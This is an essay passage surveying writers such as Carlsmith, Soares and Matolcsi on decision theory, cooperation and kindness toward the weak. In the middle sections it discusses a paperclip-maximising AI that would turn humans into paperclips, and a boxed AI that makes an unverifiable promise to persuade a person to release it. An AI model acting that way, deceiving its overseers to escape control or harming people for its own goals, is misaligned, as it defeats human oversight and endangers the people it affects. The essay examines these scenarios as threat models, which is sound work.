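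DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* applies the tickle defence to everyday life and concludes that most supposed real-life examples of Newcomb's problem aren't like it. If you have seen the polls and noticed how you feel about voting, you may learn very little more about what others will do by voting.

One of Matolcsi's commenters thought that nobody understands this kind of correlation well enough to say that people overestimate it. The commenter recalled a tentative suggestion by Yudkowsky that you should imagine you have never seen a poll but know a lot about which voters resemble you, and then learn how you voted. That would give a larger estimate of the correlation than a rule that sets aside everything the polls already reveal. Still, someone who cares about the country can vote without settling which estimate is right.

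### The stranger who can't repay you

The collapsed stranger is a harder test for theories based on exchange. In a later essay, *The Early Christian Strategy*, Alexander considers tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat gives no guidance about poor or sick people who have done nothing wrong but can't return a favour.

The Golden Rule handles this case better, at least on Parfit's reading, which *The Possibility of Evolution and Morality* describes as unconditional altruism. Herbert Gintis and colleagues argue that unconditional altruists will lose out in evolution to people who help only those they believe to be cooperative. Even if they are right about which behaviour spreads, that doesn't mean you should leave the stranger in the street.

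Gauthier's theory protects only people you want to cooperate with. Even when it does protect someone, it may give the wrong reason. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an egoist beats up a homeless man for fun and gets away with it. Gauthier can call this a mistake, because the egoist would have gained more from being the sort of person who keeps fair bargains. But that makes it the same kind of mistake as saving too little for retirement, and the man's suffering matters only indirectly.

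Carlsmith once found this objection decisive but now finds it less so. If all reasons come from what a person cares about, an appeal to self-interest may be the only argument that could persuade an egoist. Even so, it is odd that the theory could protect a machine with no experiences because it has something to offer, but not a creature that suffers and can't bargain.

Under Alexander's bargain between rich and poor, you should help because you might have been the one on the ground. This covers more people than Gauthier's theory. But if you follow EDT and update on what you see, you know that you are the one standing, and your choice is mainly evidence about other people who are standing too. The bargain is also harder to extend to an animal that could never have agreed to it or returned the favour. Someone who simply doesn't want the stranger or the animal to suffer will help in all these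 cases.

### Cooperation without kindness

Soares thinks many people wrongly expect agents that follow FDT or UDT to be friendly. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips will cooperate with a similar agent because that produces more paperclips. It will turn humans into paperclips for the same reason if they have nothing to offer it.

Soares compares an unconditional cooperator to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. If the rock is the only other player in a prisoner's dilemma, you should defect and get 3 instead of 2. Cooperating with the rock can be better if other players respond to how you would treat it.

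Suppose 10% of your opponents are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with players who would cooperate with a rock. If you cooperate with rocks, you get 2 every time. If you exploit them, you get 3 from the rocks and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1.2. With these payoffs, exploiting rocks is worthwhile only if they make up more than half of your opponents.

This might give a selfish agent a reason for mercy, but only if there are powerful agents who care how others treat the weak. Soares doubts that there are many, at least when they are weighted by how much they have to offer. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* also argues that humans couldn't reliably make a deal with a selfish AI even if they had something it wanted.

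Suppose an AI locked in a box promises you half the universe if you let it out. You can't tell whether it will keep its word, so you put the probability at 50% and release it for an expected quarter of the universe. But you would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to you, so the AI gains nothing by keeping its promise and loses half the universe. To make the promise worth keeping, you would have to understand the AI well enough to release it only if it was going to keep its word. Soares thinks that people who could do that could probably build an AI that shared their values instead.

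Soares thinks the AI might sell stored copies of us to kind aliens. Its decision theory would make it willing to sell, but we would owe our survival to the aliens' compassion.

Acausal reasoning can also favour cruelty. Suppose a ruler suffers 100 thefts a year and loses 10 units from each. If thieves could predict that the ruler would torture anyone caught stealing, there would be only one theft, and the ruler would lose another 50 units by torturing that thief. The policy reduces the ruler's losses from 1,000 units to 60. A ruler who always follows the best policy would then torture a starving thief in secret, even if this could no longer deter anyone. But if the ruler cared enough about the thief to count the torture as a loss of 5,000 units, the policy would be far worse than putting up with the thefts.

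Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily prevent such waste. As *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains, an agent can choose the best strategy given what it knows and still end up in a conflict that leaves everyone worse off. People who refuse to give in to threats can remove the incentive for some cruel policies, but this protects only those whose refusal the threatener can predict.

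In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith distinguishes being nice from cooperating for practical reasons. ("Clippy" is a nickname for the AI that wants paperclips.) Being nice includes giving some weight to what others want for its own sake. If you woke up in an alien civilisation and were strong enough to kill everyone in it, the aliens' wish to live would be a reason not to. The practical benefits of tolerance, such as avoiding damaging conflicts, usually depend on the two sides having roughly comparable power.

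Suppose some aliens are peaceful, don't suffer, and spend all their resources on paperclips. Carlsmith thinks you should mostly leave them alone, even if you could take over their factories and produce something much better. This resembles the respect for boundaries that Critch expects distant civilisations to agree on, but Carlsmith's reason still applies when the other side is too weak to matter to any agreement.

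Carlsmith doesn't think every preference deserves equal weight. A sadist who wants to torture people in his own backyard doesn't deserve the tolerance we would give a neighbour who wants to fill his with paperclips. The boundary between one person's sphere and another's is often unclear, and Carlsmith doesn't claim to have a settled answer. He also thinks the practical reasons for tolerance could matter a great deal while humans and AI systems have comparable power.

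### Extra kindness for the sake of distant agents

Matolcsi thinks acausal reasoning may justify some additional kindness, even from people who are already kind. Matolcsi doesn't expect enemies on Earth who have never thought about FDT to become nicer because an FDT follower is nice to them, but an alien who does think about it may be kinder to another alien who shares the follower's values. This is the idea behind evidential cooperation in large worlds.

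This reasoning would matter most in close cases. Suppose a favour would reduce your welfare by 10 units and increase someone else's by 9, and you value their welfare as much as your own. Ordinarily, you shouldn't do it. If the good news about distant agents adds 20% to the benefit, the total rises to 10.8 units and you should, but if it adds only 1%, the total is 9.09 units and you still shouldn't. Nobody knows how to estimate this percentage.

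Matolcsi therefore advises that we mostly try to keep good options open for ourselves and others while we understand so little about who else exists and how our choices relate to theirs. Matolcsi also recommends lying and backstabbing less and showing mercy to the weak, since these habits seem somewhat likely to have helpful counterparts elsewhere.

*An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* reaches a similar conclusion about the strange worlds Matolcsi cares about, where things may not be as they seem. Because it is so hard to know what would help there, Matolcsi recommends becoming wiser and more virtuous in the usual ways, by being brave, kind, honest and fair, while still looking for ways to do good on a large scale. For Matolcsi, this might mean calling grandparents slightly more often than a strict calculation about the visible world would support.
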